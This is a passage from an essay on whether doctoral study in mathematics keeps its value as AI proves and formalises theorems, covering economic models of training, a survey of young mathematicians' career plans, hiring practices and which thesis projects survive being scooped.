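The Turkish students spent six hours practising methods they had just been taught, whereas a PhD student spends years on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Handing the work to AI could harm PhD students more, because more of their training consists of struggling, or less, because they have chosen their subject and can usually tell when they don't understand something. For a supervisor, the most useful result is that GPT Tutor did no measurable harm, even though it was built on much the same technology as GPT Base. Etingof and Gerovitch recommend the same arrangement, in which AI gives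 hints and diagnostic problems instead of solutions, and suggest adding oral exams to test what students understand.

### A reserve of experts

Even if Gowers turns out to be wrong, and a model working alone does better than any person working with one, a country might still want mathematicians, just as it wants firefighters on days without fires. Etingof and Gerovitch, who make this comparison, argue that nobody can predict which expertise the future will need or produce it at short notice, because it takes years of training and research inside a professional community. It also decays unless people keep using it.

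A country that stopped training mathematicians would need years to start producing them again. If it stopped admitting doctoral students in 2027 and resumed in 2035, its first new mathematicians would finish in about 2041, assuming they took the median time for an American PhD. The youngest mathematicians from before the pause would then be in their late thirties, and many experienced thesis supervisors would have retired. Jeremy Avigad, who works on formal proof at Carnegie Mellon, gives a reason to expect that people will still need trained mathematicians. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he says he thinks mathematics is essential for using AI safely and for people to keep control of their own decisions.

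The comparison with a fire brigade has a weak point, because firefighters can put out fires. If AI goes wrong in an area where it far surpasses people, it's not obvious that mathematicians could do much about it, however well they had kept in practice. They would be most useful if AI became unavailable or too expensive, or if somebody needed to check a claim without trusting any company's model. Those possibilities are real and justify keeping some mathematicians in reserve, but the argument doesn't establish whether that means a tenth of today's profession or all of it.

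The argument for keeping a reserve of mathematicians also concerns what society gains, while a student has to consider their own gain. Firefighters draw a salary while they wait. If nobody pays for a reserve of mathematicians, it will shrink, however valuable it is, because each student bears the cost of training and everyone shares the benefit.

Economists have started to model how this kind of shrinkage could happen. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. The skill is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down, so novices can learn it only by working alongside someone who has it. Novices will accept lower pay to learn from a better expert, but pay can't go below zero, and they can't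 borrow money to pay the expert because a bank can't repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and automating beginners' tasks makes that labour less valuable.

Once machines can do some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The others find places with weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker teachers themselves. Nobody loses a job in this version of the model, and output rises immediately, but growth slows down. In Ide's formula, the economy grows each period by a factor of n^θ, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ measures how exceptional the best experts are. Ide illustrates the model with θ = 0.5 and automation that cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2:

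before: √1.7 ≈ 1.30
after: √1.2 ≈ 1.10

So growth falls from 30% a period to 10%. With machines twice as productive as novices, output jumps by 68% at first. After three periods, or roughly 30 years on Ide's assumptions, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines, and the gap then widens.

The opposite can happen if the technology saves experts so much supervision time that each can take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI looks more like displacement, but that evidence is about junior workers in occupations exposed to AI and does not directly cover universities.

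This account fits mathematics only in part. It is right about tacit skill, since a supervisor may reject an approach without quite being able to explain why. It is less accurate about what students give in return for training. Supervisors in pure mathematics rarely need a student's labour, and they offered gentle first problems more to help the student than to get work done. Students contribute mostly by teaching, which AI has so far disrupted less than proving. If supervisors take fewer students, it will probably be because suitable first problems have become hard to find.

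Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo get a sharper threshold from a related model in *Training in the Age of AI*. The threshold applies to the ratio between the output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, careers are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below e, experts have less left to teach that anyone would pay for, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make the career collapse. Kellogg Insight (2026) attributes this to two effects of AI, which takes over the apprentice's tasks but can also raise what a trained expert achieves.

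If AI works at the level of a second-year student, and a trained mathematician using it produces four times as much as a student just above that level, the mathematician's career is safe. If AI reaches the level of a good postdoc, and the mathematician produces only twice as much as someone slightly better than that, the career isn't safe. For proving alone, this ratio of output has probably become meaningless on many problems, because no novice outperforms AI on them and often no expert does either. The ratio would have to compare output in whatever work mathematicians do next.

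*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a larger danger. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An investor, for example, needs to know both how stocks and bonds work and how much risk they can personally bear (MIT Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). AI that gives accurate personal advice removes the reason to learn, so general knowledge stops growing. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people readily stop making an effort, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the advice stays good. People can therefore be better off with a somewhat less accurate AI.

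Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model is made up of identical people who never overlap with their elders. Real communities have older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the paper's main results. The model also assumes that general knowledge comes from human effort, but in mathematics AI is now adding theorems to the stock directly. It is less clear whether a Lean proof that nobody has understood counts as general knowledge.

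### Mathematics as something people do

Some mathematicians think this discussion starts from the wrong question. Tarik Aougab argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) that mathematics is by definition a human practice, so machines can no more do all of it than they can do all the dancing. People could still lose the opportunity to practise it at a high level. Aougab wants to protect the time, space and resources that people need to think, and regards the profession as only a proxy for these. Aougab writes that it might not be so bad if the career died, provided that something like a universal basic income let people spend their time on mathematics anyway.

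This view has a long history. David Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In *Letter to a worried student*, David Madore (2026) tells a student who was thinking of leaving the subject much the same thing. Madore writes that open problems were meant to be milestones on the way to understanding, and that AI companies collect them like trophies. Madore also blames mathematicians for overvaluing hard problems and the glory of solving them. In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, says that using AI to keep up in the race to publish is like doping. She wants slower mathematics that values detours, explanation and shared ideas.

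If they are right, automation can't make slow training pointless, because the slow work is itself the purpose. A person who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true gains nothing from knowing only that a computer has checked it. But this argument helps a student's morale more than their finances. A reader, billjr, replied to Gallagher that marathon running is a hobby for most people, and that American funding agencies may lose interest in a subject that has cut itself off from progress in the other sciences. Mathematicians spent decades telling governments that their work was useful, and billjr thinks it would be hypocritical to change that argument now.

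AI could also become better than people at explaining mathematics, and students might then understand a subject faster by learning from it than by writing a thesis. This is compatible with Madore's claim that computers can't understand things for us, since people would still do the understanding. Nor does that claim show that six years of original research are better than six years of reading. Gowers would answer that readers never acquire a solver's insight. That may be true, but the argument then depends again on whether people need that insight.

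Mark Braverman (2026) argues more assertively in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and that they should decide what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, sums up its theme as "a final stronghold", in which mathematicians impose their will about which mathematics is interesting. Nobody can automate a community's preferences in quite the way they can automate proof. But a machine could propose good questions, and Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually be better than people at choosing them. Mathematicians would then still be free to care about what they liked, but fewer people outside the field would have a reason to pay them for it.

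Economists would say that a doctorate is partly consumption. Some students would happily spend six years on mathematics even if they knew it would never raise their pay, just as other people spend money on travel. For them the understanding argument is enough if they can afford the lost income. It's much weaker for a student with debts or a family to support, who also needs at least one of the other arguments to hold.

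### Doctorates that no computer can check

Most subjects have nothing like Lean. A model can propose that a protein does a certain job in a cell, but somebody has to make the protein and test it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. The study comes from Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, and its figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent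 AI users.

These savings are much smaller than the 60% in the example of the mathematician. Seven hours out of a 40-hour week is 17.5%, which by the same formula would raise output per hour by 21%, not 150%. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If a quarter of the saved time goes on checking, the gain falls to about 15%. Even that assumes that scientists can turn the spare hours into results, which they often can't while waiting for an experiment to finish.

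José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the result, he put the question to Google DeepMind's research agent, Co-Scientist. Two days later he had five possible explanations, and the top one matched the team's. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* estimates that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. They would still have needed the experiments that showed it was right. Confirming a correct guess may now take only a few hours in mathematics, but it takes much longer in microbiology.

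So the skills of a laboratory doctorate are in a better position for now. When hypotheses become easy to produce, the ability to test them becomes scarce by comparison, and the people who have it should benefit. Ide's bargain also still holds, because doctoral students in these subjects get their training largely in exchange for bench work, which AI hasn't taken over. Their skills in reading the literature and suggesting explanations are as exposed to automation as a mathematician's. Mihai Codreanu told Annelies Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he expects people to keep validating results at least in the short and medium term. About half of the scientists surveyed also said that AI encourages them to choose safer projects, which could leave many students testing similar, fairly obvious ideas.

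The survey does not cover history, philosophy or other fields that also lack experiments. In these fields, a result stands only if other experts find it convincing. Checking results takes trained readers, who may have far more to read if research is automated. That could make a doctorate more valuable, or it could overwhelm the people who have one.

Laboratories may automate too. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Mathematicians can use a better language model on the day it is released, but each laboratory has to buy, install and maintain its own robots, so a biology student starting in 2027 will probably get more warning than a mathematics student.

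## What is happening to mathematicians' jobs and students' plans?

The economists' models describe what automation might do to a profession over decades. In mathematics, the observable change so far is in what young people expect. On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, spoke at Berkeley to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," he told them, or at least into a very different one. People got angry and interrupted every slide with questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

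### A survey of 268 young mathematicians

A week later, a survey began that reached many more people. Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, three mathematics graduate students at MIT, had planned to survey only their own department for a letter to it about AI. But the questionnaire spread, and by 8 October they had 268 anonymous responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly American. The three students published the results on 29 October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, according to *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群* (严肃的人口学八卦, 2026), a Chinese essay on why AI affects young people most.

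One question asked whether the probability of "continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". It had gone down for 69.9% and up for about 9%. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* give the answers to some of the other questions, which lean the same way:

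| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in their own research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Of the respondents, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided. When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy".

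Most of them use AI anyway. Among those who described how, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results, and 13% have had it write a complete proof. More than 60% of users pay for a subscription themselves, DeepTech reports, and about 17% of the 268 spend $200 a month on the top ChatGPT plan, which is $2,400 a year, or 7% of a $35,000 stipend. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to fear of falling behind in publishing. OpenAI announced in November that it would extend free access to as many as 200,000 researchers, so some students may soon be able to stop paying.

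Some senior mathematicians have offered the reassurance that if AI finds the proofs, people will still turn them into survey articles, textbooks and lectures. More than half of the survey's respondents would rather leave mathematics than do only that. Some asked who would fund such work for long, and expected AI to learn to do it too.

This is a bit surprising, because the respondents' top reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or enjoying beauty, with solving problems third. One respondent offered an explanation by comparing an AI proof to a bridge that suddenly appears between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and you can walk across, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge had to go there.

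### How far to trust it

The question about staying in academia measures how students' chances of staying changed, not how likely they are to stay. A student whose chance fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. DeepTech's headline, that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting, therefore overstates the results. The 8% who had already decided to change their plans are a better guide to how many people will leave soon, though this is a low estimate because so many others hadn't decided.

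The 268 respondents weren't a random sample, since people chose whether to take part, and according to the survey report they don't represent the whole profession. A random sample of that size would pin down a figure like 70% to within five or six percentage points, but self-selection can cause a larger error. Suppose that out of 1,000 young mathematicians, 500 had become less likely to stay and 500 hadn't. If 14% of the first group and 6% of the second responded, the survey would have 70 answers from the first group and 30 from the second, and it would report 70% when the true figure was 50%.

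A gap like that is quite possible, because only a small share of students answered the survey. With 921 new American doctorates a year and a median of 5.8 years to finish, there are at least 5,300 mathematics doctoral students in the United States. Even if all 228 or so graduate students who answered were American, they would be about 4% of that total. People upset about AI are also probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

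But for the true figure to be as low as 25%, pessimists would have had to be seven times as likely to answer as everyone else, which seems too large a difference for a short questionnaire passed among friends and colleagues. So the share of young mathematicians who had become less likely to stay was probably between 40% and 70% in early October.

The survey's timing was also unusual. It opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release. No participant knew that the Riemann hypothesis was about to be resolved. If the survey were repeated in December, the answers might be gloomier, or the shock might have worn off.

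Some of the gloom reflects wider worries about AI rather than mathematics. 严肃的人口学八卦 compares two international Pew Research Center surveys. In 2025, older people were more anxious than younger people about AI in general. By 2026, younger people were at least as anxious as older people in almost every country, and those aged 18 to 34 were by far the most anxious about work.

A second questionnaire may help show how far people's views depend on whether their jobs are secure, which the MIT one can't easily do. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), by the Bristol mathematician Mark Hagen, asks researchers where they stand in the profession and in the economy as well as what they think. Hagen admits that it isn't a rigorous survey either. The answers are public, so people may be less frank about their employers than they were in an anonymous form.

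### Jobs, admissions and money

Job counts would be better evidence than expectations, which can be wrong, but they lag because universities hire and admit people once a year. Most American departments advertise in the autumn for people who will start the following autumn. Anyone who began a doctorate or a postdoc in September 2026 applied around the end of 2025, before AI had settled a famous problem. AI's proofs therefore can't have caused any fall in admissions or advertised posts in 2025 or early 2026, and funding is a much more likely cause.

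Nobody can yet measure what AI has done to academic jobs in mathematics, because the figures aren't available. The current admissions round is the first that the summer's results could affect. Departments will know in the spring of 2027 how many students accepted places, and national totals will take longer. The number of new PhDs will respond last. A collapse in applications this winter might not show up in that number until around 2033, when those students would have graduated.

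There is better evidence about budget cuts, although it comes from biomedicine. In March 2025 the Trump administration was tightening policy on science funding and foreign students. Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School and colleagues noticed that the postdocs they were interviewing for a study of American biomedical laboratories were anxious, so they sent a survey to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) reports that a third of those who said they had been likely to pursue an academic career six months earlier no longer were. Almost a quarter of those who had expected to stay and work in the United States had changed their minds.

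This study has a sounder design than the MIT survey because the researchers chose whom to ask. Its weakness is that respondents had to recall how they had felt six months earlier. AI is unlikely to have influenced the answers much, since in March 2025 it was still months away from a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, let alone a research result. So uncertainty about money and visas was enough to put off a third of would-be academics.

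You can't subtract that third from the mathematicians' 70% to get the effect of AI, because Sadun and colleagues counted people who had stopped being likely to stay, while the MIT survey counted any decrease. Biomedical laboratories also depend on grants more than most mathematics departments do. Judging by the timing, most of the recent change in the MIT survey is probably due to AI. Its question about staying in academia didn't mention AI, so some people may have been thinking about funding. But the funding trouble was well over a year old by then, and the question covered only the last couple of months, which were full of news about AI proofs.

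In future it will be harder to tell whether a job was lost to a lack of money or to AI, because a department with a tight budget could leave a post empty and give AI as the reason. Nearly 70% of the MIT respondents worried that research money for pure mathematics would flow to private AI companies. One of them reasoned, as a university manager might, that a postdoc costs $40,000 a year while $2,000 buys a professor plenty of AI. That comparison leaves out teaching, which many postdocs do and the $2,000 doesn't buy.

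Teaching is also the main reason to expect that mathematicians' jobs won't disappear quickly. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that universities still teach in person, even though students have had excellent lectures and textbooks online for years. Endowments also fund some posts, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything but academic mathematics. Both arguments apply more to existing posts than to new ones. A department can keep all its professors but not replace the next one who retires, which would leave fewer openings for students who graduate in 2033.

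Etingof and Gerovitch write that people with mathematics doctorates have historically had excellent job prospects outside universities because employers value their analytical skills. But they say that every profession now faces the same questions as mathematics and that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction. So jobs outside universities, the usual fallback, are less certain than they were, and past employment figures can't measure the change.

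Mathematics has new funding, but little of it is for jobs. In October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for workshops, checking AI results and work on common standards. A commenter on Terence Tao's blog, quoted by DeepTech, estimated that the whole sum would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs and said the programme mostly helps the companies get their own output checked.

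### Why a list of papers counts for less

A young mathematician's career has depended mainly on papers, and AI makes papers much quicker to produce. Limiting how many papers people may post online would do little to change this. A cap of two a month, for example, would still allow 24 a year, far more than almost any mathematician used to write.

For a hiring committee, the trouble is that a paper no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones as well as it did. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are really strong. Before AI, 16 of the 20 strong applicants might have had a good paper, and 8 of the other 80. With AI the numbers might look more like this:

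| | Strong applicants with a good paper | Others with a good paper | Chance that an applicant with a good paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 67% |
| With AI | 19 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 28% |

The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Everybody has more papers, the papers may all be correct, and a committee that relies on them does only slightly better than the 20% it would get by choosing at random. Committees could count only papers that AI couldn't have produced, but that standard keeps rising, and few people in their twenties could meet it.

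The German mathematician Moritz Kassmann told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that being the first to prove a theorem was still the main standard for promotions and appointments until the end of August. According to DeepTech, he wants clear exposition, building a community and opening up new directions to count for more. On 13 November the German Mathematical Society called on the whole profession to create new conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure from evaluation.

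### Hiring people for what they can explain

Etingof and Gerovitch make the most concrete proposal, which is for committees to rely less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work. The idea is that a person who has put their name to a proof without understanding it will struggle when someone asks why one of the assumptions is necessary, or what goes wrong in a slightly different case. A candidate who studied an AI proof until they could answer any such question would have the understanding the committee was looking for, so it wouldn't matter much who found the proof.

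The weak point of interviews is the time they take. If 300 people apply for a post and two committee members spend an hour with each, that takes 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks for one person. Departments would surely interview only a shortlist, drawn up from papers and letters of recommendation. Most applicants are rejected at that stage, so interviews wouldn't help them. Interviews also favour people who are confident, quick and fluent in the committee's language, and some excellent mathematicians are none of these.

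Hiring based on conversation also depends on people being willing to talk, and the survey suggests they are becoming less willing. Some respondents no longer mention their current work at conferences or list future directions at the end of their papers, because a colleague with a good AI model might do the work first. One respondent described a research group that showed a visitor a problem it had been stuck on for months. They agreed to work on it together without AI, but a few days later the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI.

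An opposite proposal would protect people who don't use AI. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) quotes a mathematician named Weinreich, who wants departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid it and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. The post raises the question of whether such papers could cite results that did use AI. If not, a number theorist could no longer rely on the Riemann hypothesis and would have to work only with what was known in 2025. The rule would also be very hard to enforce and would favor applicants who lie over honest ones, because a committee can't tell from a finished paper whether its author asked a model for the key idea.

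DeepTech reports that few departments have clear rules on how much AI use is acceptable or how committees should judge work that AI contributed to. More than half of the survey's respondents gave their own department a failing mark for its response to AI.

### A student who is leaving and a professor who says stay

On 20 October an anonymous PhD student published an open letter, Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student had intended to become a researcher but now plans to leave academia after the doctorate. The student attributes this to a love of the slow technical work itself, not to job security or AI's ability to do better mathematics. That work includes failing at a lemma for weeks, going for a walk, coming back with another idea and gradually seeing why the answer had to be what it is. The student was baffled that senior colleagues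 had welcomed OpenAI's October release as an escape from this kind of work.

Terence Tao uses "Math 2.0" to mean a mathematics that puts less weight on solving open problems and more on explaining results, connecting them and making sense of what AI produces. The student agrees that this work is valuable but doesn't want to do it for a living. Many other young mathematicians seem to feel the same, since more than half in the survey would leave a profession that only digested proofs.

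The letter also argues, apart from any question of taste, that established mathematicians can direct AI well because they spent years failing at hard problems, and that they now seem happy to let AI take that experience away from their successors. Gowers defends slow training for much the same reason, and the letter asks who will still provide it. Some survey respondents had asked their supervisors questions and been told to ask AI. Others had been asked by professors to check AI-generated proofs.

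Álvaro Lozano-Robledo had already addressed students like this one in an essay of 8 October on Tao's blog, which begins with the advice to "keep calm and carry on studying math." An undergraduate had asked him whether academic mathematics would still have room for passionate people who aren't among the brightest, and whether AI would overtake people in research within five or ten years. Lozano-Robledo feared losing a whole generation, since students who had been heading for graduate school were now considering careers as far from mathematics as law. He admitted that his answers might not hold up over time. He sensibly told students to ask many people and to distrust anyone who sounds very sure of the future, a caution that also applies to his own optimism.

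The letter objects to someone's remark that it is "paradoxical" not to want to study a field in the middle of a scientific revolution. Lozano-Robledo thought the remark might be his, since he had said something similar in a video. Proofs and Prompts (2026) published his reply three days later, under the title *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*. In it he asked every mathematician with a permanent job to read the letter, and he shared it with his own students. He agrees that revolutions can badly harm the people who live through them, as the Industrial Revolution did, and that those with secure positions have a duty to protect those without. But he thinks trying to preserve the old way of working only delays the change and leaves the profession less prepared for it.

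He mainly argues that nobody is in charge of what mathematics becomes. He points out that Tao speaks only for himself and that many mathematicians disagree with Tao. He thinks the field most needs to keep the people who can see it heading for disaster, so students who dislike Math 2.0 should stay and help build something else.

That answers part of the letter well. If Math 2.0 is only one possible future, the student may be giving up a career over something that never happens. Mathematicians could also decide to protect unaided problem-solving in graduate training, though the student doubts that this would be enough. The argument is weaker on the loss the student feels most. Mathematicians can change what they reward, but they can't make a solved problem unsolved, and much of the pleasure the letter describes comes from discovering something nobody knew. Reforming the profession is also a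 lot to expect of students, who have the least power in it. Professors sit on the hiring committees, and a student who stays for ten years to push for reform may never get a permanent job.

The two don't disagree about whether to finish a doctorate. The anonymous student intends to finish and doesn't suggest in the letter that other students should stop halfway. A third-year PhD student can therefore wait for the first hiring figures before deciding on an academic career, but someone who hasn't started yet has to give up several years of ordinary pay before finding out.

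## Which projects keep their value, and how should student and supervisor set them up?

Students who go ahead with a doctorate have to choose a topic without knowing how fast AI will improve. It helps to ask what they would have left if somebody else got the main result first, because some projects would still make a thesis and others would leave only a folder of notes. Six kinds of project compare roughly like this:

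| Project | What AI already does | What the student learns | What is left after being scooped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise question from a recent paper | Answers many of them from one prompt | How to find a proof | The technique, but little to publish |
| A new theory or better definitions | Proves the lemmas | Which ideas are worth having | The definitions, if other people use them |
| Explaining or simplifying a machine's proof | Writes guides and shorter proofs | One important result in depth | A different explanation, which may be better |
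| Formalisation | Whole books and famous proofs, in weeks | Precision, and Lean | Definitions that a person has checked |
| A problem with data or partners outside mathematics | Solves the problem once somebody has stated it | How to turn a practical problem into mathematics | The data, the model and the partner |
| A problem attacked jointly with AI | Much of the technical work | Depends on who does the thinking | Whatever the student added |

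The column on AI is based on results from 2026. The columns on learning and on being scooped are judgements, because AI has been this good for less than a year and nobody has yet followed students with different kinds of topic to the end of their PhDs.

### Questions with a definite answer

By October a single prompt to a leading model could answer about seven in ten lemma-sized questions, so a precise question from a recent paper is a poor core for a thesis that will take years. Working on one is still good practice. Etingof and Gerovitch expect problem solving to matter less as something mathematicians publish but to stay essential in training. A supervisor could therefore give a beginner a question that a model has already answered, withhold the proof for six weeks, and then go through both solutions with the student. That recovers most of what Gowers liked about gentle problems, and the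 supervisor knows that the question has an answer of reasonable length. But the student loses the thrill of being first, and nobody has tested whether students try as hard when someone already has the answer.

The questions in a thesis can also stay valuable after the thesis is finished. On page 40 of his 1989 thesis, Lance Fortnow asked how interactive proofs in which a checker questions a single powerful prover are related to those in which it questions several. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) says a paper by Adam Bouland and colleagues helped answer this question, which he lists among several of his open questions that people have been solving with AI's help. A student who writes down good questions while working on a thesis still gets credit for asking them, even if a person or an AI answers them first.

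Another option is for a student and a model to work together on a harder problem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), an established mathematician, describes working this way. Idrissi asks models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and try proofs, and has finally gone back to years of notes on ideas marked "for later". When an argument looks promising, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically.

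That last step is important because the models' errors aren't independent. Suppose each of three models overlooks a particular gap one time in five. All three would miss it one time in 125 if their errors were independent, but could miss it as often as one time in five if they all overlook the same kinds of gap.

A student who can't yet read a proof critically is in a weaker position. Manuel Rivera of Purdue University thinks AI is especially risky during a PhD, because students build the maturity to judge its output by getting stuck and finding their own way out. His *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) therefore requires students to disclose whether and how they use AI in both their studies and their research.

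Joint work with an AI is also easy for others to reproduce, since anyone with the same subscription can have much the same conversation. A student who only typed in the question has nothing left after being scooped, but one who contributed an idea, such as Rajagopal's that dense sets might behave like geometric series, can use it again elsewhere.

### Formalisation was supposed to be safe

Until this year, formalising known theorems looked like one of the safest projects in mathematics, because the work was slow, few people could do it, and there was an enormous amount to do. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project, expected to take years, to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude finished a formalisation first, in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing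 Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that it has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, followed seven weeks later. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of agents formalised it in 24 days and 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). People still had plenty to do, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. But most of them worked on the engineering, and the job took less than a month. If a student had started formalising either theorem as a thesis in 2024, others would have done it before the student finished.

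Buzzard is still formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. He is working from a more modern proof than Anthropic's agents, which formalised a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's original argument, as he explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists defend this kind of persistence. They point out that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal version is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics, and they think Anthropic's code probably has little lasting value. Their other example is a result about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A team was formalising it when the company Math, Inc. used AI to overtake them in February. The team tried to clean up the company's code, but found this more trouble than starting again and threw it away. They then formalised the result properly, with a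 lot of help from AI.

This suggests a narrower safe option, building libraries that other people can use, though even that may not last. In November the company that formalised the classification released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a single library of 16 million lines, with permanent tags connecting every formal statement to the passage it came from. The library is a month old, so nobody knows yet whether mathematicians will find it as usable as one written by hand.

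A person still has to check what the formal statements mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed so.

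The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the ones describing the 26 exceptional groups. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. If a wrong definition left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass the checker. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker while leaving it true, so somebody should still read them. This would be useful work for a student who knows group theory, and at 50 lines an hour it would take 112 hours, or about three weeks of a doctorate.

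The agents' work also raised new mathematical questions. Besides small errors, the published proof had 34 problems that needed real attention. The most substantial was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Axiom's team had to find another route. A student who knows the subject might find a thesis topic in a gap like that. Formalisation therefore looks like a good skill and a good way to find problems, but no longer a good thesis by itself.

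### Making sense of a machine's proof

A proof can be correct without helping readers understand why the result is true. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One way to prove this is to check that going from n² to (n + 1)² means adding 2n + 1, the next odd number. Another is to start with one dot and build larger squares by adding L-shaped borders along two sides. Each border has two more dots than the one before, so the borders add the odd numbers in order, and most people then feel they know why the fact is true. Hundreds of AI proofs from this autumn still lack an explanation of this kind.

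The best recent example of people doing this work comes from computer science. Suppose you want to connect four towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and these are the possible links:

| Link | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

You can take the cheapest links in order, skipping any that joins towns you have already connected. You take A–B and B–C, skip A–C, and take C–D, for a total of 7. The result is a minimum spanning tree. With millions of links, sorting them by cost takes slightly longer than reading the list once, and computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. A method that uses random choices already achieved this. The best method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build.

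Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed that gap on 23 November, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The problem had been open for decades, and Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with minimal intellectual intervention by people. They then carefully verified the argument and worked to simplify and clarify it. By the end of the month, another paper on network algorithms, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), had cited theirs.

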